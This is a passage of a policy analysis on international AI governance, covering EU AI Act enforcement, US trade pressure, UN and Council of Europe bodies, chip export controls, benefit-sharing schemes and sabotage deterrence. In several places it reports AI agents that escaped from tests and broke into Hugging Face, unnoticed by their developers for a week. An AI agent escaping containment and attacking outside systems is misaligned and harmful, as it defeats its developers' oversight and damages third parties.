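The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Training above that threshold is legal, but the developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

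The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains how a case would proceed. The Commission's AI Office first sends a binding request for information, and a developer that gives false or incomplete answers risks a fine. If the answers are not enough, the Office can evaluate the model. Commission staff can also interview the company's employees. Fines can reach 3 per cent of annual sales, and in an extreme case the Commission could restrict a model or have it withdrawn or recalled, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

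These penalties differ greatly in size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has annual sales of €50 billion, a fifth of them in Europe. The largest fine would be €1.5 billion, while exclusion from Europe would cost the developer €10 billion in sales every year. It would therefore accept testing and reporting rules that cost a few hundred million. But if the EU ordered it to give up a line of research worth €20 billion a year worldwide, it would do better to leave Europe. So the EU can probably use access to its market to secure tests and incident reports, but not a pause, unless other large markets make the same demand.

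So far the Commission has asked questions. Its AI Office sent its first requests on 29 August, and in the autumn it asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from tests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had been reporting incidents as the law requires. But the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she added that the companies do not always know what their own agents are doing. In early December, Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* relayed a Bloomberg report that formal investigations of both companies could begin that month or in January.

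Those investigations would test how far the Act extends. Some lawyers argue that it covers only models already on the market, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing. A Commission official answered that the rules do not apply during a test but do apply once a model escapes and affects the European market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Even if the courts accept this, the Commission could act only after an escape. On that reading, a developer could train a dangerous model and use it internally without breaking any European rule, as long as the model stayed contained.

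The European Commission has also had trouble getting access to models. In May 2026 OpenAI offered it access to a model with strong cyber abilities, but four or five meetings with Anthropic had produced no access to its Mythos model. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that only Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no comparable law behind it, had tested Mythos directly by then. Britain got access first through technical skill and good relations, although the Commission now has stronger powers and is building its own test facilities.

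### Pressure from Washington

The Trump administration treats European technology rules as an attack on American companies. In August 2025, days after settling a tariff deal with the EU, Trump threatened new tariffs and restrictions on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory (Avaz's *EU se suočava s prvim testom nakon krhkog trgovinskog primirja s Trampom*). That December, the American trade office named European companies that might suffer, including SAP, Spotify and the French AI developer Mistral. TechRadar's *EU gears up for even more tough tech enforcement in 2026* adds that the United States imposed travel restrictions on Thierry Breton, a former commissioner. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick hinted that lower steel tariffs would depend on looser digital rules.

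In July 2026 members of Congress asked for a formal trade investigation, which can lead to tariffs (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). Trump then said the US would investigate EU trade practices (CBS News, 2026, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*).

Most of this pressure concerned older laws on competition and online content, not the AI Act's safety rules. It hasn't stopped enforcement. The Commission fined Google €890 million in July and sent its first questions to AI developers the following month. The EU can also retaliate, and after the 2025 threat it had the option of imposing tariffs on €93 billion of American goods. But a rule that slowed American frontier development would probably provoke a stronger reaction than questions about incidents, and that reaction could harm more than Europe's exports.

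Europe also depends on American AI. In June 2026 the US government partly lifted its limits on exporting Anthropic's latest models. The Armenian news site Mitk (2026) reports that those limits had alarmed Europeans, who already feared that Trump might cut off their access to American technology. This dependence weakens the EU's threat to exclude a model from its market. A ban would hurt the developer, but also any European companies that need the model to defend their networks, and the US government can withhold the model before the EU bans it.

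### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has drafted a legally binding treaty on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. The United States, under Joe Biden, signed on the first day, as did Britain and the EU, and Canada and Japan followed in 2025. Signing the treaty does not oblige a state to carry it out. The treaty takes effect once five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it.

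Parties to the convention must make sure that public authorities, and companies acting for them, respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI. They must assess risks, give people a way to challenge harmful uses and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. For other private companies, each party may either apply the convention's principles or address the risks through other suitable measures. Governments report to a conference of the parties, which cannot punish them.

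The treaty exempts most of the activities that a limit on frontier AI would have to cover. It does not apply to national defence. No party has to apply it to activities that protect its national security, although these must still respect international law. Research and development on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The drafters persuaded governments to take part by leaving out the subjects on which they had most to lose. American negotiators had also pressed for latitude in how governments treated private companies, and the United States probably would not have signed without it.

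### The United Nations and the calls of autumn 2026

The UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals and summarise the evidence without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting open to every UN member, which the Assembly scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither deals with military AI. When the Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour and two, including the United States, voted against.

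The Dialogue gives developing countries a voice that an invitation-only summit does not guarantee, and the panel gives them expert assessments that few could produce alone. Neither body can impose obligations on states, and although the Security Council can, the United States and China each have a veto there.

AI dominated the UN's opening week in September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face attack. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) recounts that the scientific panel warned on the Monday that safeguards were "unravelling". The next day, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", and Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On the Wednesday, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face asked the Security Council for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI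 developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* reported that, a year earlier, more than 200 prominent people had asked governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026. Governments have not yet agreed on a text, with a few weeks left before that deadline.

The most specific proposal that week came from Finland and Norway. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) calls for mandatory tests before release, shared reporting of serious incidents, and exploration of an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. It was signed by 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission, including both Finland's president and its prime minister, though many reports counted 22 countries. The United States, China, Britain and France had not signed.

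The call was written to attract signatures. It does not ask anyone to slow down or set a threshold. It promises not to widen the gap in access to AI and to give every region expertise and trusted evaluation, which may help explain why Kenya and South Africa joined. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, told Politico he would like a body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency within the UN. But he wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the idea merely because of the UN label, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. He presumably had Trump in mind.

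France organised its own meeting on 9 November, where leaders from eight other countries joined Macron, along with US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the heads of several AI companies. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the resulting Paris Call commits developers to independent evaluation and to building ways to shut their systems down, and governments to providing secure channels for whistleblowers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, but dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* lists only six governments among the signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. Britain, Japan, Sierra Leone and the United States are not on that list, though they took part in the meeting.

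Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed afterwards that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. The French announcement gives no timetable and no penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), so fear of punishment cannot explain caution about signing. Governments that do not sign such a text may want to avoid a precedent or a quarrel with Washington.

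### China's organisation

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China had proposed and which will have its headquarters in the city (Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026)). The founders include Russia, Belarus, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African states and twelve Asian states, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The organisation is outside the UN system, although Guterres attended the ceremony.

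China's World AI Cooperation Organization makes poorer countries a more tangible offer than the UN does. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* lists training, joint research, the sharing of open-source models, and a forum where a country's economic weight is not supposed to matter. This matches what developing countries have requested elsewhere. The final declaration of the 2025 G20 summit in Johannesburg, which the United States did not attend, linked AI to digital infrastructure and help in building skills, according to Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*.

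China's Foreign Ministry says the organisation will promote safe and orderly development, but it has announced no limits that members must accept. Joining is therefore very weak evidence of whether a country would accept restraint, though it does show that technical help attracts members. If a future agreement tied such help to compliance, some of these governments would have a reason to comply. But Beijing would also gain influence over them, and Washington could easily reject the arrangement for that reason.

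### A coalition without Washington or Beijing

Some analysts want middle powers to stop waiting for the two leading countries. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* proposes that the EU, Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea pool their money and research to develop their own AI. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has called for coalitions of like-minded countries to build and govern the technology. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that Britain should help lead them, and suggests that the Finnish and Norwegian call may be a sign that middle powers are learning to coordinate.

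The obvious objection is that allied and smaller states have too little compute to matter. The European Council on Foreign Relations says that the United States and China host about 90 per cent of the world's supercomputing capacity, and that in 2024 they released 73 leading models against 13 from everyone else. It also concedes that catching up is probably too expensive for any one middle power. The objection is strong if the aim is to build a rival frontier model, and a third competitor might make restraint harder anyway.

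Countries without large data centres can still impose conditions on AI developers by refusing their products. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants every country to exclude companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. The EU alone has 450 million consumers, and together with Japan, Canada, Britain and India it could make leaving their markets too costly for almost any developer. Some members of such a coalition could also restrict essential supplies, such as Dutch and Japanese chip-making machinery. A coalition with good test laboratories could publish credible findings about models, even when developers would rather describe the models themselves.

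Even so, these powers would cover only products that developers want to sell and chips they have not yet bought. A coalition could not inspect a laboratory in California or Shenzhen, and could do little about a model that an army or a company used only internally. It could not impose a limit on Washington and Beijing, but it could prepare standards, train inspectors and make safety harder to ignore, all of which would be useful if the two governments later agreed on one.

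Holding the coalition together might be harder still. On 15 November, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined the United States in a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. It commits them to cooperate against the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reports that an American official expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign within days. Most of the states that could pressure the United States through chips are therefore already coordinating their chip policy with it, or are expected to.

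### Why these governments sign

Governments will usually sign a text that carries no consequences just to be included in the talks. That explains most of the signatures at Bletchley and New Delhi, so they should not be counted as support for a binding limit. The refusals are more informative. Governments refused even non-binding principles when military strength was involved, and they joined the Council of Europe's convention only after its drafters had exempted defence and most research.

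Technical help is a more promising incentive, especially for countries that have little expertise and no frontier AI development to give up. Market access mainly influences companies, and Europe can use it because its market is large. A single small country that excluded OpenAI would mostly deprive its own citizens of the company's products.

Fear of dependence has pushed European governments towards rules and home-grown technology, but it also makes them careful with the United States, which supplies their models and much of their security. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed the Finnish and Norwegian call in September and the American supply-chain declaration eight weeks later. They could sign both because the call was for tests and an institution to be explored, and the declaration was for secure supply chains. If Washington opposed a limit, they would have to choose,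 and many allied governments would probably wait for the United States to move first.

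## Export controls on AI chips, as pressure and as an offer

A few states decide who can buy the best AI chips. Since October 2022 the United States has used that power to hold China back, and it has persuaded allies to help. It could also offer chips to states that accept limits on frontier AI, but it has never publicly made China that offer.

### A supply chain with few owners

American companies, usually Nvidia, design most advanced AI chips. Factories then print the circuits onto silicon with light, a process called lithography. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. Japanese companies supply other machinery and materials, and South Korean companies supply much of the memory. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates 90 per cent of advanced AI chips, and that the United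 States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the whole supply chain.

The AI chip supply chain is much more concentrated than the market for nuclear equipment. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, counts one to three companies at many steps of the chip chain, against 6 to 59 makers for each type of nuclear good under export control. This concentration also gives some allies something close to a veto over American controls. If the Dutch company ASML sold its best chipmaking machines to China, American controls on finished chips would probably matter much less within a few years.

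Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States also claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology or software, which include nearly every advanced chip from Taiwan.

### Four years of controls

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The first limit depended partly on how fast chips could exchange data, so Nvidia slowed the connections on its best chips and kept selling them to China. A year later Commerce switched to a test based on computing power per unit of chip area. It also extended its licensing rules to 43 countries to stop Chinese buyers from using middlemen, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023).

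In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered almost the whole world. It sorted countries into three groups (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Close allies could buy chips almost freely, and states under an American arms embargo could buy almost none. The rest received allocations, which a government could raise by signing a technology-security agreement with Washington. Nvidia complained that the rule risked squandering America's advantage (Semafor, *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence*, 2025). In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, 2025).

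Trump then loosened the controls on China itself. In December 2025 he said that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers its H200, a chip from 2023 that is still useful for training. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions that followed in January. Shipments to China could not exceed half of those to American customers, and the chips had to pass tests in the United States, where the government collected a 25 per cent tariff on them.

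The latest rule, released on 16 November 2026, restricts Chinese companies' access to rented computing. The 2023 controls had barred exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), companies took this to mean that a Chinese firm could not buy the best chips but could still rent time on them in Malaysia or Singapore. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million points of "total processing performance". A chip's points are its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 performs about 2,000 trillion eight-bit operations a second, which gives it about 16,000 points, so the limit equals about 750 H200s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote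 Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure, citing TechCrunch.

At 40 per cent of peak speed, 750 H200s would need a little over six months to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that linked data centres count together. A Chinese company can apparently still rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected centres, which would help it serve customers but would be little use for training a frontier model.

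The rule may not survive in this form. Commerce had earlier advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, and had backed a bill in Congress to extend its powers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that, according to the official announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, a sign that the administration was split. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), data centres that already rent to Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence, which gives them until mid-February 2027.

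### How the Netherlands and Japan joined

The October 2022 rules stopped American toolmakers from supplying China's most advanced chip factories, but Dutch and Japanese competitors could still sell to them. Washington asked the Dutch and Japanese governments for matching controls. The Dutch government had already withheld the licence that ASML needed to ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China, after American pressure in 2018 and 2019.

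The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding in January 2023 but never published it. That July, Japan began to require licences for 23 kinds of chip-making equipment. In September, the Dutch did the same for ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet machines, the generation before extreme ultraviolet. The United States extended its own equipment controls in October, apparently to match its allies' controls, according to Mondaq.

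Washington could threaten to control the allied companies itself. In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that Washington had told allies it was considering using the foreign direct product rule against ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron if the companies kept giving China access to advanced technology. When the United States extended the rule to more chip-making equipment in December 2024, it exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had comparable controls. Both governments thus kept the power to license their own companies. The United States had also made licensing easier for some companies based in allied countries, but there is no public record of any payment.

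The companies lost less than they had feared. ASML could not sell its best machines in China, but China's share of its sales rose from about 14 per cent in 2022 to 36 per cent in 2024. Chinese factories were buying the older machines that were still legal, partly to build stocks. This helps explain why the Dutch government was willing to agree. Belfield also cites shared concern about Chinese capabilities and the value of the American alliance.

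These allies probably would not consent as easily to a limit on AI itself. Washington asked them to stop selling certain goods to China while the rest of their market grew quickly. A worldwide cap on training compute could reduce demand for chips everywhere, so it might cost ASML, Tokyo Electron and TSMC far more than the Chinese sales they gave up.

### What denial does to Chinese incentives

A penalty encourages restraint only if restraint removes it. Suppose chip controls lower China's payoff by 1 point in the low-risk version of the constructed example. If the controls stay in place whatever China does, it gets 2.6 by racing against a restrained rival and 2 by joining in the restraint, so it races. If Washington lifts the controls whenever China shows restraint, China gets 3 from restraint and still 2.6 from racing. Restraint is then better even if the United States races, with a payoff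 of 0.6 rather than 0.2. The actual controls resemble the first case, because Washington has never named a limit on Chinese AI that would end them.

Supporters can answer that controls create something to trade, whatever their original purpose. The H200 decision partly supports this, since it followed trade negotiations and showed that Washington will bargain over chips. But Washington did not ask for any limit on AI in return.

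Chinese companies want the chips. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that by the end of October a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, around three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia model that American rules allow.

The Chinese government has been much less eager. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the US export controls chief, told Congress that only a very small quantity of H200s had reached China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Beijing let the first ones in during August, case by case. Each company had an American allowance of up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China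 under case-by-case import licenses*). By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without import approval, while several large Chinese internet companies had obtained only about 10,000 each. On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter. It gave no reason (AsiaOne, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*).

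So the low H200 imports reflect Beijing's willingness to accept slower AI development now to avoid depending on American chips later, rather than weak Chinese demand. Kessler had defended the sales as a way to strengthen the American technology ecosystem, which Beijing did not want to help. Beijing is leaving 600,000 useful chips in storage, so it will not give up much for permission to buy more.

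### How quickly China can replace the chips

Critics of the controls say that they give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry, after which Washington will have nothing left to trade. There is good evidence that China is building one. Huawei has brought forward the launch of its Ascend 960DT, a chip for training AI, from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* also reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of the current model, the 950DT, in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. Morgan Stanley expects Chinese companies to hold 86 per cent of their home market for AI chips by 2030, up from less than half in 2025, according to UDN.

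That forecast is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Chinese share will rise if both governments keep Nvidia out, even if Chinese factories make few chips. Huawei's output is harder to estimate. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that the company would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while Bloomberg reported a few months later that it planned to make about 600,000 of its main model in 2026. Both figures are now old, and neither is an audited count. In September 2026, Huawei's Eric Xu said the company could not meet demand even in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

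The 950DT performs about 1,000 trillion eight-bit operations a second, half the rate of an H200. Tom's Hardware lists a rate twice as high for the H200, apparently because it counts a shortcut for calculations with many zeros, which the American limit excludes. The H200s in Hong Kong match the raw speed of about 1.2 million 950DTs, more than seven times as many as DeepSeek plans to install. If Huawei also leaves out the shortcut, its 960DT will match the H200's speed in 2027, more than three years after Nvidia introduced the H200. Chinese engineers have built a prototype deep ultraviolet lithography machine, but analysts expect it to take years to reach ASML's production standards.

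China would probably have wanted its own chips even without export controls, since its campaign for self-sufficiency began well before 2022. The controls made that goal more urgent and guaranteed customers for domestic chipmakers, but they also kept the best chipmaking machinery out of Chinese factories. American leverage should therefore last for some years, perhaps until about 2030, though Washington can hardly count on it to support a limit meant to last decades.

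The controls also affect what Beijing believes about American aims. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible in technologies such as advanced chips. China's commerce ministry answered the rule on rented computing by promising unspecified countermeasures, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). A government that thinks its rival wants to keep it behind will find it harder to trust that rival to honour a joint pause. Still, the suspicion caused by the controls has not ruled out modest cooperation, such as the September agreement on an incident channel.

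### Three plans that use access as a reward

O'Keefe, who used to work at OpenAI, named his plan after the 1953 American offer of peaceful nuclear technology. Members would hold frontier developers on their territory to common safety standards. The states that gain most from AI would share the benefits, especially with poorer members. All members would coordinate export controls so that outsiders could not undercut them. International experts and other members would check how well each government applied the standards. A state that broke them could be expelled and lose access to frontier chips and software.

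Belfield would make chips the main reward. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, exporters would sell large quantities of the best AI chips only to countries that an international agency had found compliant with its safeguards. He argues that states with safety rules would not want to supply a "compute haven" that undercut them, much as high-tax countries resent tax havens. He also thinks that buyers could not avoid the safeguards by stockpiling, because chips go out of date within months or years. The price of the H200 in China suggests that he is too confident, since older chips can become more valuable when a buyer cannot get anything better.

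*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) analyses the wider range of things that a leading state could share. It suggests that sharing could make a race less intense by making it less damaging to lose. A follower that expects a share of the money and useful technology may prefer that to an expensive race it would probably lose.

| | Chips for Peace | Secure Chips Agreement | Sharing AI benefits |
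|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives | States that gain most from frontier AI | States that control the chip supply | Leading AI states and companies |
| What they give | Cheap use of models, computing capacity, training, cash | Permission to import many of the best chips | Inputs for AI development, use of models, or money |
| Condition | Safety rules at home and controls on outsiders | Compliance with an agency's safeguards | A safety agreement, if the giver asks for one |
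| China | Left open | Probably outside at first, with a way in | Possible, under tight restrictions |

The United States already offers chips as a reward, though not for accepting binding limits on AI. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, advised the government to keep helping the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia build secure data centres, with safeguards to ensure that neither overtook the United States in compute. Those conditions protect the chips and the American lead, but they do not restrict what anyone may train.

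### Making the promise credible

A promise to share the gains from AI later is hard to believe, because the state that makes it may be far more powerful by the time it has to share them. Smaller promises have a poor record. Dennis and colleagues point out that only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the UN target for foreign aid in 2023. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns so that profit above the cap would go to its non-profit parent, but it removed the cap in 2025, when it had become far more valuable.

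Beijing would also reasonably put a low value on an American promise of chips for 2030, given how Washington has handled its chip rules. Washington dropped its worldwide licensing rule within four months of publishing it. In November 2026 it announced that the 2023 rule had always prohibited renting chips to Chinese companies, although lawyers and data-centre owners had thought otherwise for three years.

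Delivering the promised benefit in small instalments would help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a follower loses 6 from a ten-year pause and the leader promises a benefit worth 10 at the end. If the follower gives the leader an even chance of keeping the promise, the promise is worth only 5, so the follower refuses. If the leader instead delivers 1 at the start of each year, and the follower loses 0.6 from each year's pause, the follower can resume work whenever an instalment fails to arrive. The leader is also safer, because a follower that takes an instalment and then cheats gets at most 1 without pausing. The leader could also deposit money with a third party and forfeit it if it stopped delivering.

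However, instalments work only while the follower can still resume its programme. After several years without frontier training runs or new chips, it might be too far behind for the threat of resuming to matter.

The form of the benefit also determines which side has to trust the other. A company can cut off access to a model on its own servers at any time, so the recipient has to trust the giver. Chips, cash and model parameters require the giver to trust the recipient, which could leave the agreement and keep them. O'Keefe thinks the plan may depend on benefits that help the recipient but would be of little use to it if it defected, and he does not claim to know how to design them.

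### Why the offer could backfire

Chips offered to a state as a reward for restraint would also help it advance faster if it later abandoned the agreement. A shipment large enough to please Beijing, for example, would shorten the time China needed to catch up. Hardware locks might reduce this danger, but a government worried about dependence has obvious reasons to refuse chips that foreigners can switch off. Money is a safer reward, although the government receiving it could use it to buy chips.

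Sharing technology could even start a race, according to theoretical work that Dennis and colleagues cite, because it narrows the gap between leader and follower, and a follower that would have stayed out may decide it can win. They also warn that a powerful state could use promised benefits to force weaker ones into policies against their interests. Belfield expects rich importers such as Saudi Arabia to resent any system that lets only some states own the best chips.

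The rewards may also be worth less than their designers hope. If useful AI spreads through ordinary markets, states can get it without signing a treaty. Chinese developers already publish capable open-weight models, so access to an American model is valuable only to the extent that it is better than those, at least for ordinary uses.

Access to chips is likely to influence countries that host data centres more than it influences China. Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need American licences for advanced chips, unless the chips are going to American-owned companies that meet reporting rules. When deciding whether to grant a licence, the US Commerce Department will consider how well the country's government cooperates on enforcement. In the week before the licensing rule appeared, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports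 and power use. A promise of reliable chip supplies could probably win more disclosure of this kind from governments that have no frontier AI developers to restrain.

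## The threat of sabotage as a reason to negotiate

Export controls can slow a rival's AI projects, but a government that feared a decisive defeat might try to stop them by force. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the threat of sabotage could restrain both the United States and China. Neither could expect to win a race to superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks) if the other would sabotage its projects, so both would gain from limits they could verify. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

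### The argument in steps

1. A state that alone had superintelligence could dominate every other state, or could lose control of it and endanger them all.
2. Rival governments understand this and can tell when such a project is getting close.
3. They are able to disrupt the project badly enough to keep it from succeeding.
4. They would do so despite the risk of retaliation.
5. Each government expects this of the other, so neither counts on winning.
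6. Both therefore do better under limits they can verify than in a race that ends in sabotage.

Disruption could mean covert interference, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres or, at the extreme, wider hostilities. The authors order these by severity so that a state can begin with small measures and give its rival a chance to back down. They say they are not advocating attacks.

IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* points out that the theory combines a prediction with a recommendation. The prediction is that sabotage, or the threat of it, will keep the United States from building superintelligence alone. The recommendation is that the two countries should advance slowly together while each remains able to stop the other. A reader can accept the prediction and still think it reckless to encourage such a standoff.

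### Whether a small lead could become decisive

Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubts that either country could gain a decisive advantage, since they are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a small lead could grow enormously in an "intelligence recursion", when AI systems do AI research without human help. If a leader seven months ahead reached that stage and then advanced ten times as fast as before, it would make almost six years of ordinary progress by the time its rival got there.

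In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps, at different times in different fields, rather than in one leap. He also expects scientists and factories to need years to turn its discoveries into usable advantages. That seems right for new weapons or medicines, but less so for cyberattacks, which don't require manufacturing.

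The theory depends on what governments believe, though, especially the one behind in the race. If Beijing agrees with the Chinese analyst Li Yan that the race is not winner-takes-all, it has little reason to risk a war over an American AI project.

### Seeing how close a rival is

Satellites can find data centres, and customs records give some idea of who has chips, but neither shows how good the research is. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) illustrates this with DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025, which needed much less hardware than American models and surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations. Research is also harder to monitor because it is spread over many laboratories. A spy who can measure a rival's progress can probably steal the research too, so each side has good reason to keep the other's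 spies out.

Governments could make mistakes in either direction. Arnold imagines American officials who see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it is about to pull ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud service. Suppose, hypothetically, that a rival has a 5 per cent chance of being close to a decisive lead in any given year, and that intelligence services raise the alarm 80 per cent of the time when the rival is close and 10 per cent of the time when it is not. Only about 30 per cent of their alarms would be real, so an alarm would be a poor basis for attacking a nuclear power.

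Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not governments adopt their advice. They also say security at most AI laboratories is lax enough for a capable state to learn what happens inside. Arnold agrees that American laboratories are easier to spy on than Chinese ones. This supports the theory somewhat, because China is behind and would need to watch the United States more closely than the United States would need to watch China.

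But even perfect spying would reveal only what the developer knows, and OpenAI took a week to link the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. Developers also can't reliably predict how well their next model will find software flaws, according to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). MIRI is an American research institute that favours stopping advanced AI development well before superintelligence.

### A recognisable point at which to act

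MIRI tests the theory against seven conditions for successful deterrence and finds the biggest weakness in its red lines, the thresholds that would provoke sabotage. Hendrycks had suggested on X that one red line could be thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. He expected this stage to last for months and to be visible to rivals. MIRI answers that a state that waited so long would have almost no margin for error. A rival could also approach the line in steps so small that no single one would justify an attack. Training a model to write better software will probably also make it better at AI research, so ordinary commercial work brings a state closer to the same line.

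David Abecassis, another critic, thinks the automated stage might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections range from months to years. They also argue that a red line need not be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on vital infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. The generals have never said exactly how destructive, yet no rival has tested the threshold by bringing down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a threshold as vague as artificial general intelligence (AGI) would not work.

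The comparison with the power grid is only partly convincing. Everyone would notice a national blackout, and a foreign government would have to decide to cause one. But companies automate research gradually, for commercial reasons, and could cross the line before their own government noticed.

MIRI would put the red line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in large data centres, because inspectors and spies could detect those more easily. But an early line would also hold back a lot of harmless AI. A threat to enforce it would also be harder to believe, since a government would be less willing to attack over a new data centre than over imminent superintelligence.

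### How much delay sabotage would buy

Developers can recover from many kinds of sabotage. MIRI notes that they can restore an earlier version of a damaged model, and that their hardware is spread over many sites. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In war games about superintelligence, the American and Chinese teams have often sabotaged each other and then carried on at a slower pace. MIRI's author had not seen a game in which sabotage, or even air strikes, stopped AI development. A handful of games is weak evidence, but these results don't support the theory that the threat of sabotage gives states a reason to negotiate.

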